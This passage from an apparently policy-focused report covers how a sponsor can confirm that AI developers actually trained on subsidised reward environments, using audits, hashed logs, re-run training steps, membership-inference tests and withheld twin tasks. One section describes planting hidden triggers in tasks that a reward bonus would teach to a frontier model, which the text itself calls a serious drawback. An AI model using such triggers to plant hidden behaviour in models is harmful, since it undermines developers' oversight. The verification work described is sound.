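The minimum could be, for example, an average of 256 qualifying rollouts per task, with no more than 512 counted for any one task. An average allows for a model that masters one task after 50 rollouts and needs 500 for another. At $7.50 each, 256 rollouts cost $1,920, so a $900 payment covers less than half of the computing, and the developer has a reason to run them only if it also values the training. If the rollouts were only 100,000 tokens long, the same number would cost $384, and a developer could profit from training it had no use for. The sponsor therefore has to set the minimum and the payment together.

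The rule also encourages developers to use larger groups for hard tasks. At a 2% pass rate, groups of 8 seldom contain a success, so a developer would need about 1,700 rollouts to get 256 that qualify. With groups of 64, it would need about 350.

A developer might try to create differences in the scores by cutting some attempts short so that they fail, or by giving a small bonus for brevity so that equally good answers receive different totals. The contract should count only the approved grader's scores and require the developer to use its normal length limits. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in training a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from computers the project did not control, whose owners could save money by ending attempts early. The project's software therefore accepted an attempt only if it had reached the maximum length or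 the model had given a probability above 10% to stopping there.

The developer could also make the updates too small to matter. The contract should require it to use the same learning rate (which controls the size of each update) and the same weighting for these tasks as for similar tasks in the run. Some training methods can update a model from a single attempt by comparing its score with a predicted score. A developer that uses such a method should be able to agree on an equivalent measure before training starts.

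### Fine-tuning, benchmarks, copies and internal models

A developer can get value from an environment without using it for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain list two other uses, benchmarking and supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts. One startup employee told them that requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarking by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

**Fine-tuning on successful attempts** means training a model to imitate good rollouts. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that this is practical when good attempts are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not, and that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer it. Such imitation can transfer a great deal of skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved the rollouts from 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on a small open model,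 then trained a fresh copy of the starting model to imitate only those from the final step. On three benchmarks, the copy came within one percentage point of the final performance of the model trained by reinforcement learning. The rollouts included failed attempts, so this was not quite ordinary fine-tuning on successes.

Fine-tuning should count, but at a lower rate, since it can need much less computing. The sponsor could give half credit for each rollout the developer generates while looking for successes, provided that scores differ within the group and the developer trains on the successes. At that rate, 512 rollouts per task would meet the minimum.

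Using an environment only as a benchmark should not count as delivery. The model attempts the tasks and the grader scores them, as in training, but the weights do not change. Because the records can look very similar to training records, the auditor has to link each group of rollouts to a weight update. A sponsor that also wants developers to test their models on such tasks should pay for that separately and use different ones.

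Developers will often train on **modified copies** of the environments they buy. They may rewrite instructions, move tasks into their own software or generate variations. The contract should allow this, or a developer might have to choose between better training and the payment. But a modified grader could reward the wrong behaviour, so the approved and modified graders should score the same 200 attempts and agree on at least 95% of them.

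The builder also needs protection from a developer that studies its tasks, declines the licence and makes close copies. The agreement for trying out the tasks could treat any task the developer derives from them within 12 months as licensed use. Copying will sometimes be hard to tell from independent work on the same idea.

A rule that required public release could exclude some of the best uses of a model. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that the company used its most capable model at the time only internally, and a model that finds flaws in alignment research may be most useful inside a developer. The sponsor could accept 90 days of internal use on relevant work, confirmed by the auditor. The auditor's evidence would matter more in these cases because outsiders could not test the model.

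A skill can also pass from an internal model to a released one. Sheng and colleagues found that rollouts from one model can train another, so a released model might acquire a skill from tasks it never attempted. The developer should be able to count that release as delivery if its records show which rollouts the released model was trained on.

### Who has to supply the evidence

The builder usually can't prove that training took place, because the developer runs the environment on its own computers. Barber and Denain asked one founder how much customers used environments for reinforcement learning and how much they used them to generate fine-tuning examples, and the founder thought this would be "pretty hard to answer". If a contract required the builder to prove delivery, the builder would depend on the developer, which has no particular reason to help.

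The licence could give the developer a reason to train on the tasks and report it. For a $2,000 task, the developer might pay $1,100 and the sponsor a $900 top-up after delivery. The developer would have 60 days to try the task and decide whether to return it. If it kept the task but didn't report enough training by the deadline, it would owe the builder the other $900. These terms would protect a small builder from losing almost half its price because a customer changed its plans or neglected the paperwork, though some developers might refuse them.

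### Statements, auditors and sealed logs

**A signed statement** is the cheapest form of evidence. A senior officer of the developer would state how many qualifying rollouts it ran, on which tasks and for which model, and the developer would accept a penalty if the statement were false. The penalty has to make lying unprofitable:

penalty > gain from lying × (1 − chance of detection) / chance of detection

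This assumes that a developer caught lying also repays the money. If a false claim is worth $900,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty must exceed $8.1 million to deter it. Courts may refuse to enforce a penalty so far above the sponsor's loss. With a 50% chance of detection, any penalty above $900,000 would be enough. The formula leaves out damage to the developer's reputation, which would also deter lying.

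*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that breaks a rule only if it can still appear to comply. A large company tempted to exaggerate a claim probably fits this description, which suggests that modest checks could prevent most cheating.

**An auditor bound by confidentiality** can examine records that the developer would never publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, did something similar in October 2026. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of the risk report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

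Reading a report involves much less access than inspecting training records, but METR has since had more. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. METR used extensive non-public data in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

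Greater access also brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted evidence.

An auditor for a commitment could publish only the number of qualifying tasks, whether the developer met the minimum and whether the developer withheld any evidence. These facts reveal little about the developer's methods, so the developer should not be able to veto their publication. The sponsor should pay the auditor from the fund. Two specialists working for six weeks at $10,000 each per week would cost $120,000, or 4% of a $3 million fund.

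State law may make such audits more routine. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. These audits may not cover training on particular tasks, but the developer could have the same auditor check the delivery claim separately, which should cost less than bringing in a new firm.

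**Hashed logs** make it harder to rewrite the records later. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. If the developer sends the auditor a hash of each day's records, the auditor can later confirm that the developer has not altered them. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1% to the time for each training step in the experiments in *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026).

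An intact chain of hashes shows that nobody has changed a record since the developer made it, but the record could have been false from the start. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of records from reinforcement learning, makes this point about its own system. To check that the training happened as described, the auditor has to repeat some of the work.

### Re-running parts of the training

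Jia and colleagues introduced the basic method in 2021 as "proof-of-learning", a way to check who had trained a model. Two papers from 2023, now mostly of historical interest, adapted it to check how a developer had trained one. Shavit proposed that developers store detailed records of large training runs so that inspectors could enforce government rules. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, then defined a "proof-of-training-data" as a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that particular data produced a particular model. Their version has four steps:

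1. **Commit to the data and checkpoints.** The developer fixes its dataset before training and derives the order of the data from a hash of that dataset, so it can't choose a convenient order later. It saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at regular intervals.
2. **Choose segments.** After training, the verifier picks several stretches between checkpoints. It chooses some at random and others because the weights moved by an unusual amount.
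3. **Re-run them.** The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment and trains on the data that the developer claims to have used.
4. **Compare the results.** The verifier measures how far the new weights are from the reported ones:

error = distance between the two final sets of weights / average distance moved during the segment

If the weights moved 10 units in both versions and finished 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The verifier has to allow a small error because repeating the same training rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly.

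Choi and colleagues also found a test that takes less computing and detects data that a developer claimed to use but left out, the kind of cheating that matters most to a sponsor. Their models fitted recent training data unusually well for a while, and data that had been left out did not show this effect. Their main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, although confirming a suspicion still required a re-run. However, they said that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its data during training and nobody can commit to that data in advance.

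Newer systems can reproduce training exactly. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every calculation, so anyone can repeat any step of the model's initial training on ordinary hardware and get identical weights. Xia and colleagues' method requires hardware that matches the original, but it slows training much less. They tested it on fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to the model. In one trial with a 7-billion-parameter model, they planted three false records in a log of 100 steps, sealed the log, and then picked 10 steps to check. The verifier found one of the false records on the eighth check and stopped. By then it had re-run 34 steps in about 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the original training.

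That trial used unusual measurements to help choose which steps to check, which may not help a sponsor much. In longer runs with the same size of model, the 15% of steps that looked most unusual contained 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. A developer that claimed more training than it did would be skipping updates, so the auditor should choose steps mainly at random.

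The table compares the systems that come closest to what a sponsor needs.

| Source | What it checks | Largest model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, 2023 (history) | Initial training | 124 million parameters in the main experiments | About 1.3% for the cheap tests, with re-runs extra |
| Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025 | Rollouts in reinforcement learning | 32 billion | About 1% slower generation, plus the checks |
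| Donaghy and colleagues, 2026 | Initial training | 1.6 billion | Training costs about 5 times as much |
| Xia and colleagues, 2026 | Fine-tuning of a small add-on | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for exact re-runs | Training takes 13% to 50% longer at 7 billion, plus the checks |

Cryptographic proofs could eventually remove the need to show an auditor the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) produced proofs that fine-tuning used a committed dataset and kept to quotas for each source. A quota might help show that a sponsored environment supplied a certain share of the training. But each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, and the method covers only supervised fine-tuning.

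### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the auditor has to check both that the model produced the rollouts and that the developer used them to change the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues address the first problem well with software that records a compact code for the model's internal activity every 32 tokens as it writes. A verifier with the same weights can process the finished text all at once and compare the codes, up to 100 times faster than the model wrote it. The software also assigns tasks by a reproducible random rule, so nobody can pick only the easy ones. But these checks cover only the rollouts, because the project updated the weights on its own trusted computers.

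Checking the updates is harder. When Sheng and colleagues fed saved rollouts back through the original reinforcement learning method, small differences grew until the model failed. On one mathematics benchmark, its accuracy fell almost to zero by step 100. Corrections delayed the problem but did not remove it. An auditor should therefore re-run single updates or short segments from a saved checkpoint rather than the whole run.

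None of this work demonstrates a full audit of reinforcement learning on a frontier model. A sponsor can still get reasonable assurance by combining simpler checks on the developer's own hardware. An illustrative audit might work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer sends the auditor hashes of the task files and the starting weights.
2. During training, it records each group's task, rollouts, scores and model version, and the update that used the group. It sends the auditor a hash of these records every day.
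3. After training, the auditor picks 60 groups at random. It runs the approved grader again and checks a sample of each rollout against the saved weights.
4. The auditor also picks five updates at random and re-runs them from saved checkpoints.

If 5% of the claimed groups were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false group. If half of the claimed updates never happened, a sample of five would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those. Small frauds could go undetected, but a 5% exaggeration of a $900,000 claim is worth only $45,000. The sponsor's job is therefore easier than that of an inspector looking for a few items of forbidden data in a huge training run.

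Before the run starts, the developer has to agree to keep these records, since it may not be able to recreate them later. Saving every checkpoint of a frontier model would be expensive, so the auditor could choose at random which ones the developer keeps, and announce each choice only after the training update is done. Tests run from outside the company can add statistical evidence.

### Settling disputes

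Some disagreements will be factual, such as whether the developer ran 240 or 260 qualifying rollouts per task. Others will need judgement, such as whether a modified task is still the builder's task. The auditor should decide the facts first. A separate adjudicator should interpret the contract and hear appeals, so that the auditor doesn't review its own work.

The sponsor shouldn't judge claims, because it keeps the money when one fails. A panel of three would suit the role, with one member experienced in arbitration and two who understand reinforcement learning. Anthropic asks its outside evaluators to have technical expertise and to hold no equity in the company they assess. Panel members should meet the same standard for every developer and builder in the scheme, and have no recent income from any of them.

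The sponsor should appoint the panel before the first claim, pay it from the fund and give it 30 days to decide. When records are missing, the panel should rule against the party that had the duty to keep them. That party will usually be the developer, so the builder should not lose its payment because of the developer's poor records.

### A model delivery clause

The example clause below assumes the prices above. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the law that governs the contract.

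1. **Delivery.** Delivery of a task set occurs when a developer completes the minimum amount of training on it within 18 months of receiving it. The developer must train one of its main general-purpose models, not a small test model.
2. **Minimum amount.** The developer must run an average of 256 qualifying rollouts per task. No task counts for more than 512.
3. **Qualifying rollouts.** A rollout qualifies if its group received at least two different scores from the approved grader and the developer used the group to update the model's weights. The developer must apply the same length limits, learning rate and weighting that it applies to similar tasks.
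4. **Fine-tuning.** A rollout counts as half a qualifying rollout if its group received differing scores and the developer fine-tuned the model on the group's successful attempts.
5. **Testing.** Rollouts that the developer uses only to test a model do not count.
6. **Modified tasks.** A modified task counts if the developer records the changes and the modified grader agrees with the approved grader on at least 95% of 200 sample attempts.
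7. **Payment.** The sponsor pays the builder its full top-up within 30 days of the auditor's confirmation of delivery. The sponsor makes any payment due to the developer after the developer releases the trained model, releases another model trained on its rollouts, or completes 90 days of internal use on relevant work.
8. **Records.** The developer keeps the task files, rollouts, scores, update records and selected checkpoints for three years, and sends the auditor a hash of new records every day during training.
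9. **Audit.** A senior officer of the developer signs a statement of the training completed. The auditor may inspect the records and re-run samples on the developer's hardware. It may publish its conclusion and disclose any refusal of access, but it must keep the developer's methods and data confidential.
10. **False statements.** A developer that knowingly makes a false statement repays everything that the sponsor paid because of it, pays a further equal amount and loses its eligibility for three years.
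11. **No delivery.** The developer may return the tasks within 60 days. If it keeps them and does not show delivery by the deadline, it pays the builder the amount of the missing top-up.
12. **Disputes.** Any party may appeal to the adjudication panel within 30 days of the auditor's decision. The panel decides within a further 30 days, and its decision is final.

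## Testing from outside whether a model was trained on an environment

An audit depends on the developer's records and its willingness to let someone read them. A sponsor may also want evidence it can collect itself by querying the released model. One method is membership inference, which estimates from a model's outputs or internals whether a given item was in its training data.

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random trained-on item above a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the best detector that reads only the model's text averages about 0.7, which is too weak to settle whether a developer used any particular task. But a sponsor wants to know about hundreds of tasks at once, and combining the results across them can provide strong evidence.

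### Why reinforcement learning leaves a fainter trace

Supervised fine-tuning makes the text of the training examples more probable, so a tester can look for passages to which the model assigns unusually high probability. In reinforcement learning, however, the grader often checks only the final answer. The reward then does not depend on the text of the builder's reference solution, so it does not train the model to reproduce that text.

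Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured the difference on Qwen2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They chose 128 mathematics problems that the model solved on some attempts but not all, included 64 in a training set of 640 problems, and withheld the other 64. They trained one copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, using 32 rollouts per problem on each pass and a reward for a correct final answer plus a small bonus for formatting. They then tested whether the probability each copy assigned to the reference solutions could be used to identify the problems it had trained on.

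| Training | AUC of the likelihood test |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised, one pass | 0.661 |
| Supervised, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 0.493 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.494 |

The model did learn from the reinforcement learning, as its accuracy on the training set rose from 54.9% in the first pass to 71.8% in the second, and 59 of the 64 trained-on problems contributed to at least one update. Training also made the reference solutions less probable, but by almost the same amount for trained-on and withheld problems, so the likelihood test could not distinguish the two groups.

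The model's accuracy did distinguish the training problems from the withheld ones. Before training, it was correct on 14.1% of attempts at the 64 problems later used for training and 13.2% of attempts at the withheld ones, a gap of 0.9 percentage points. After reinforcement learning, it was correct on 17.0% and 8.8%, a gap of 8.2 points. The 95% confidence interval for that gap is 0.8 to 15.9 points, so it only just excludes zero. More than half of the increase in the gap came from worse performance on the withheld problems. This is one small experiment, but the method would suit a sponsor because it needs only the model's answers and the grader.

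### Detectors built for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's approach to a problem, because routes that earn rewards become habits. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look for this narrowing with a procedure called Self-Critique:

1. The tester gives the model a problem, takes its most probable answer and records how uncertain the model was at each token.
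2. The tester shows the model that answer and asks for a different line of reasoning.
3. The tester compares the two patterns of uncertainty. If they are very similar, the model may be stuck on a route that it learned in training.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two patterns, multiplied by the ratio of the shorter answer's length to the longer one's. Detection fell to near chance when Tao and colleagues left out the first answer and simply asked for an unusual approach.

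They also built a benchmark, RL-MIA, by adding known test problems to reinforcement learning data. For example, they put half the problems from two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest, into a training set of about 46,000. The other tests used two sets of logic puzzles. Self-Critique averaged an AUC of 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, while five older detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. The test sets were small, with 15 trained-on and 15 unseen problems from each year's contest, and 50 trained-on and 50 unseen problems from each puzzle set.

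Self-Critique scored lower when Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models on the same kinds of puzzle in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. It scored between 0.43 and 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 in the original work.

Zhang and colleagues propose a detector that needs only the model's text. It samples 32 answers to a task and measures the distance between each pair as the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. It then takes each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest. A low average means the model keeps writing nearly the same thing, which suggests it was trained on the task. The detector's AUC averaged 0.70 across eight models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters.

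Part of that result may come from the choice of problems, because the trained-on and unseen problems for the four public models in the study came from different collections. A simple likelihood test, which should find little after reinforcement learning, reached 0.72 on two of those models, so the collections probably differed in ways other than whether the models had trained on them. The four models that Zhang and colleagues trained are the better guide for a sponsor. On those models, the likelihood test stayed between 0.44 and 0.59, while the researchers' own detector ranged from 0.57 to 0.80 and averaged 0.68.

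Detectors with more access can do better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compare a model with its version from before reinforcement learning. Their detector combines the change in success rate with the shift in token probabilities. It had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 on models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, after being trained on labelled examples of the same kind as the test data. Detection was near chance early in the model's training and improved as the gap grew between the model's performance on problems it had trained on and its performance on unseen ones.

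The detector works poorly on tasks that the model could already do. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, the AUC was 0.88 on problems where training was still changing the results and 0.53 on problems that the model always solved. This weakness matters less to a sponsor than to most users, because a sponsor using a delivery rule based on differing scores would not pay for training on mastered tasks anyway.

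*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reads the model's internal activations while blanking out key facts in a question and rephrasing it. It scored 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 on three released models, compared with 0.44, 0.70 and 0.42 for Self-Critique. Each test used 30 problems the model had trained on and 30 it had not seen. All the unseen problems came from AIME 2026, so differences between the collections could again explain part of the result.

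Active reconstruction goes further by training a copy of the model. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) give the copy the start of a text and train it to produce the rest. The copy should recover a text more easily if the original model trained on it. They report an AUC of 0.859 on AIME problems, but the model had learned those problems through supervised fine-tuning. The method may therefore be more useful for detecting fine-tuning on successful attempts than for detecting reinforcement learning.

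| Detector | What the tester needs | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap, Dai and colleagues | Answers and the grader | Gap of 0.082 between trained-on and withheld problems |
| Similarity of answers, Zhang and colleagues | Answers | AUC of 0.57 to 0.80 on the models they trained |
| Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | Answers and some token probabilities | Average AUC of 0.64 and 0.70, but near chance in a later test |
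| Before-and-after comparison, Liu and colleagues | Token probabilities from the model and its earlier version | AUC of 0.71 to 0.84 |
| LaRA, Gwak and colleagues | Internal activations | AUC of 0.54 to 0.80 |
| Active reconstruction, Yin and colleagues | The weights | Not tested on this kind of training |

### Pooling many weak signals

Large models usually see each item only a few times in training, so single items leave weak signals. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that researchers have responded by combining evidence across a whole dataset. A sponsor can do the same with withheld twin tasks, which are made by the same builder in the same way as the delivered tasks but kept secret by the sponsor. If the released model treats the two groups differently, it was probably trained on the delivered tasks.

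The calculation below is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers above. Suppose that the detector's scores follow a normal distribution in both groups, with the same spread, and that each task's score is independent of the others. An AUC then corresponds to a distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

separation = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal curve's cumulative probability. For an AUC of 0.70 it is 0.524, which gives a separation of 0.74. With n delivered tasks and n twins, the expected difference in standard errors is:

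z = separation × √(n / 2)

With 50 tasks in each group, z is 0.74 × 5, or about 3.7. A model that had never seen the tasks would exceed 3.09 once in 1,000 tests, so 3.09 is a reasonable threshold. The last column of the table shows how many tasks each group needs for a 95% chance of exceeding that threshold.

| AUC | Separation | Expected z, 50 in each group | Expected z, 200 in each group | Tasks needed in each group |
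|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 1.8 | about 1,420 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 3.6 | about 350 |
| 0.65 | 0.54 | 2.7 | 5.4 | about 150 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 3.7 | 7.4 | about 80 |

A test with 50 tasks in each group has an expected z of 3.7, but it would pass the threshold only 73% of the time because results vary by about one standard error.

Assuming that scores are normally distributed makes little difference. A test that uses only their rank order gives a z of about 3.4 instead of 3.7 for the same 50 tasks. Assuming that scores are independent matters more, because tasks in one environment often share a document or a code base. If the builder delivers or withholds whole families of five related tasks, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of each group's average is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as large, and z falls from 3.7 to 2.5.

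Splitting each family between the two groups would avoid that loss, but the twins must not be too similar to the delivered tasks. When Zhang and colleagues reworded 300 training problems, their detector's AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. A model trained on a task would therefore seem to have trained on its reworded twin too, erasing the difference between the groups. For tasks on finding flaws in research, a twin should use a different study and a different flaw, drawn from the same sources by the same method.

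The AUC is the least certain input. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested had 32 billion. Zhang and colleagues found no clear decline with size, but frontier models are much larger and train on a far wider mixture of tasks. On one small model, their detector also scored higher for mathematics (0.80) than for code (0.69), where good solutions vary more. Training at the illustrative delivery minimum of 256 rollouts per problem might leave a stronger trace than the 64 that Dai and colleagues ran. A sponsor should plan for an AUC of about 0.60 until someone has tested a frontier model.

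### A protocol with withheld twins

The sponsor has to plan the test before delivery, since it can't withhold tasks that the developer already has. An illustrative protocol for a set of 1,100 tasks might work as follows:

1. **Split the tasks at random.** Once the builder has finished all 1,100 and they have passed the eligibility checks, an independent tester draws 100 to withhold. The developer receives the other 1,000.
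2. **Check the split.** The tester runs the detector on a model released before the tasks existed. The two groups should look alike.
3. **Register the test.** The tester files a plan with the adjudicator that fixes the detector, the number of answers per task, the sampling settings and the threshold. This prevents anyone from trying several detectors and reporting the most convenient result.
4. **Query the released model.** The tester sends both groups in a random order, with the same settings, and collects 32 answers to each task.
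5. **Calculate the result.** A computer reshuffles the "delivered" and "withheld" labels 100,000 times within each family of tasks. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 reshuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, the test is positive.

The reshuffling removes the need to assume that scores are normally distributed. Random assignment also protects a developer that trained on similar material from elsewhere, because that training should affect both groups equally.

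The groups can differ in size, in which case z is the separation divided by √(1/delivered + 1/withheld). At an AUC of 0.60, 1,000 delivered tasks and 100 withheld twins give an expected z of 3.4, compared with 2.5 for 100 of each. At $2,000 a task, the 100 twins would cost $200,000 to make. The sponsor can recover some of that cost by also using them to measure the target skill and by delivering them in a later batch.

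Querying the model is another expense. At Erdil and colleagues' price of $15 per million tokens, generating 32 answers of 100,000 tokens each for all 1,100 tasks would cost $52,800. Using only 200 of the delivered tasks would cut the cost to $14,400 but lower the expected z from 3.4 to 2.9.

The tester can calculate both the accuracy gap and the similarity of the answers from the same samples, but should name one in advance as the main result. Tasks that involve tools may need a different measure of similarity, perhaps one that compares sequences of actions.

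A developer may hide much of what a tester wants to see. Self-Critique needs token probabilities, although Tao and colleagues found that those of the three most probable tokens at each step were almost enough. If the developer provides none, the tester has to rely on text. The developer may also replace the model's reasoning with a summary. Liu and colleagues found that paraphrasing the answers with another model cut their detector's AUC from 0.75 to 0.59 in one case, and a summary could have a similar effect. A summary would not change the accuracy gap as long as the final answers stayed the same.

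Testing also exposes the twins, because the developer can save the queries. The tester should ask the developer to agree not to keep the queries or train on them, and should treat the twins as used up if the developer doesn't agree.

### Marked tasks

A builder could plant a mark in the tasks to make detection easier. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes marks such as invisible characters and cues paired with replies. After training, a tester gives the model the cue and checks for the reply. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025), marks for classification tasks succeeded more than 90% of the time, while marks in generated text varied in strength. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) seeks statistical guarantees for tests that use only a model's outputs.

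These methods work best when a model learns to imitate marked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model doesn't learn to copy the instruction, so a mark placed there may leave no trace unless the grader rewards it. For example, a builder could invent ten unusual headings and pair each at random with one of two harmless habits, such as putting the conclusion first or last. The grader would give a small bonus for the matching habit. A model that had never trained on the tasks would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten pairs, so a full match would be much clearer evidence of training than the detectors above can offer.

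The design has serious drawbacks. The bonus would give different scores to attempts that all failed at the real task, so a developer could be paid for training that taught only the format. The builder would also be planting a hidden trigger in a frontier model in the name of safety. If the builder told the developer about the marks, the developer could remove them or train on them alone. No published experiment appears to show such a mark surviving reinforcement learning at a frontier developer, so marked tasks are at most an idea for a pilot.

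### Faked traces, leaks and false accusations

A developer that wants the sponsor's money has no reason to hide that it trained on the environment, but it might exaggerate the evidence. It could do this easily with brief supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which leaves a much stronger trace in the model's probabilities than reinforcement learning does. The fine-tuning could also raise accuracy on the delivered tasks through memorisation.

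A developer that trained on the tasks without a licence could try to avoid detection by paraphrasing the model's answers, or by recognising the test queries and sending them to another model. Testers could make the queries harder to recognise by using several ordinary accounts and mixing the tasks with unrelated questions, if the developer's terms of service allow it.

Leaked tasks can leave a real trace in a model whose developer never used the environment, so a positive result doesn't show how the model was exposed to them. A contractor might post the delivered tasks online, or one developer might train on another model's answers to them. Zhang and colleagues' detector scored 0.76 on problems that a model had been exposed to through distillation, which is training on a stronger model's answers. *Leaky Students* (2026) presents a separate test for a form of distillation in which the student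 model generates its own attempts.

If several developers take part, the sponsor can give each a different random selection of tasks. If one developer's model then shows signs of training on tasks that only a competitor received, the sponsor knows to look for a leak or unlicensed copying. The sponsor could also withhold fewer tasks overall, because tasks withheld from one developer can go to another.

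Training datasets often share sources, which makes it harder to tell whether a developer trained on a particular environment. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced more than 99.7% of 1.45 million training examples to 20 original sources. If a builder adapts a public problem set, a developer may have trained on the originals without using the builder's files. The random split guards against this confusion only if the originals are equally common in both groups, so the builder should use new material and declare anything it has adapted.

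Even with a strict threshold, the test will sometimes flag an innocent developer. If a sponsor runs 40 tests a year at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it has a 4% chance of at least one false alarm that year. When misconduct is rare, false alarms make up a larger share of positive results. Suppose 1% of tests involve a developer that used the tasks without a licence, and the test catches 70% of those cases. About one in eight positive results would then be false. The sponsor should keep a first positive result confidential, repeat the test on fresh twins and let the developer respond before going public.

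### Supporting an audit

These tests should not trigger payment. At an AUC of 0.60, even the larger design, with 1,000 delivered tasks and 100 twins, would fail to confirm about 7 of 20 honest claims. A positive result can't show whether the developer ran 50 rollouts per task or 500, or whether it used reinforcement learning. It also can't show whether the commitment caused the training, because training that the developer had planned anyway leaves the same trace.

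Paying when training is detected would also reward memorisation over general skill. The tests look for a difference in performance between delivered tasks and their twins, but an environment that teaches a general skill should improve performance on both. Liu and colleagues found it harder to detect training when the improvement spread to unseen problems. A developer paid on detection would have a reason to overfit its model to the delivered tasks, and a builder would have a reason to make tasks that are easy to memorise.

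The test helps the auditor decide how closely to check a developer's records. If a developer claims delivery and the test finds no trace of training, the auditor could check 120 groups of rollouts instead of 60 and re-run ten updates instead of five. The developer should still be paid if the records pass this closer check. If the test finds a trace in a model whose developer has reported no training, the sponsor can ask for an explanation and refer the matter to the adjudicator.

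The auditor can also run a stronger version of the test inside the company, using checkpoints saved before and after the training. Comparing the change on delivered tasks with the change on the twins would remove any difference that existed beforehand. With both checkpoints and their token probabilities, the auditor would have the access that Liu and colleagues' detector needs, and the developer would not have to release its weights.

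## Setting the price and the size of the fund

A sponsor that can confirm delivery still has to decide what to pay for it. The price has to be high enough for a capable builder to start work, but overpaying gets the sponsor less training for its money. The form of payment also matters, because a builder can collect some kinds of subsidy without making many tasks.

### Why a subsidy may not produce more tasks

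Kremer and colleagues turn the hold-up problem into a formula. In their model, a vaccine maker keeps only a share β of the value of the vaccine minus the running cost of producing it, although it has already paid for the whole factory. It therefore adds capacity only until:

value of one more unit = running cost + capacity cost / β

An organisation that owned both the factory and the vaccination programme would not divide the capacity cost by β, so it would build more.

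For a reward environment, the running cost is close to zero, and the capacity cost is what the builder spends on making tasks. If a task costs $1,000 to make and the builder expects to bargain for half of its value to the developer, the builder will make only tasks worth at least $2,000 to the developer. It won't make a task worth $1,500, even though that task could leave both companies better off.

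In the model, a plain top-up paid per unit adds nothing to a sole supplier's capacity. For example, a $2.4 million fund that pays $1,500 per task covers 1,600 tasks. A builder that makes 400 tasks a quarter collects the full $2.4 million in one year, and a builder that makes 100 a quarter collects it in four. If the unspent money earns interest inside the fund, the slower builder loses nothing by waiting. Kremer and colleagues find that a plain subsidy also fails to add capacity when several suppliers compete.

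The developer can also bargain for part of the subsidy. The fund pays out only if the developer takes the tasks, so the developer can demand a lower licence fee in return. A sponsor can prevent this by fixing the fee in advance.

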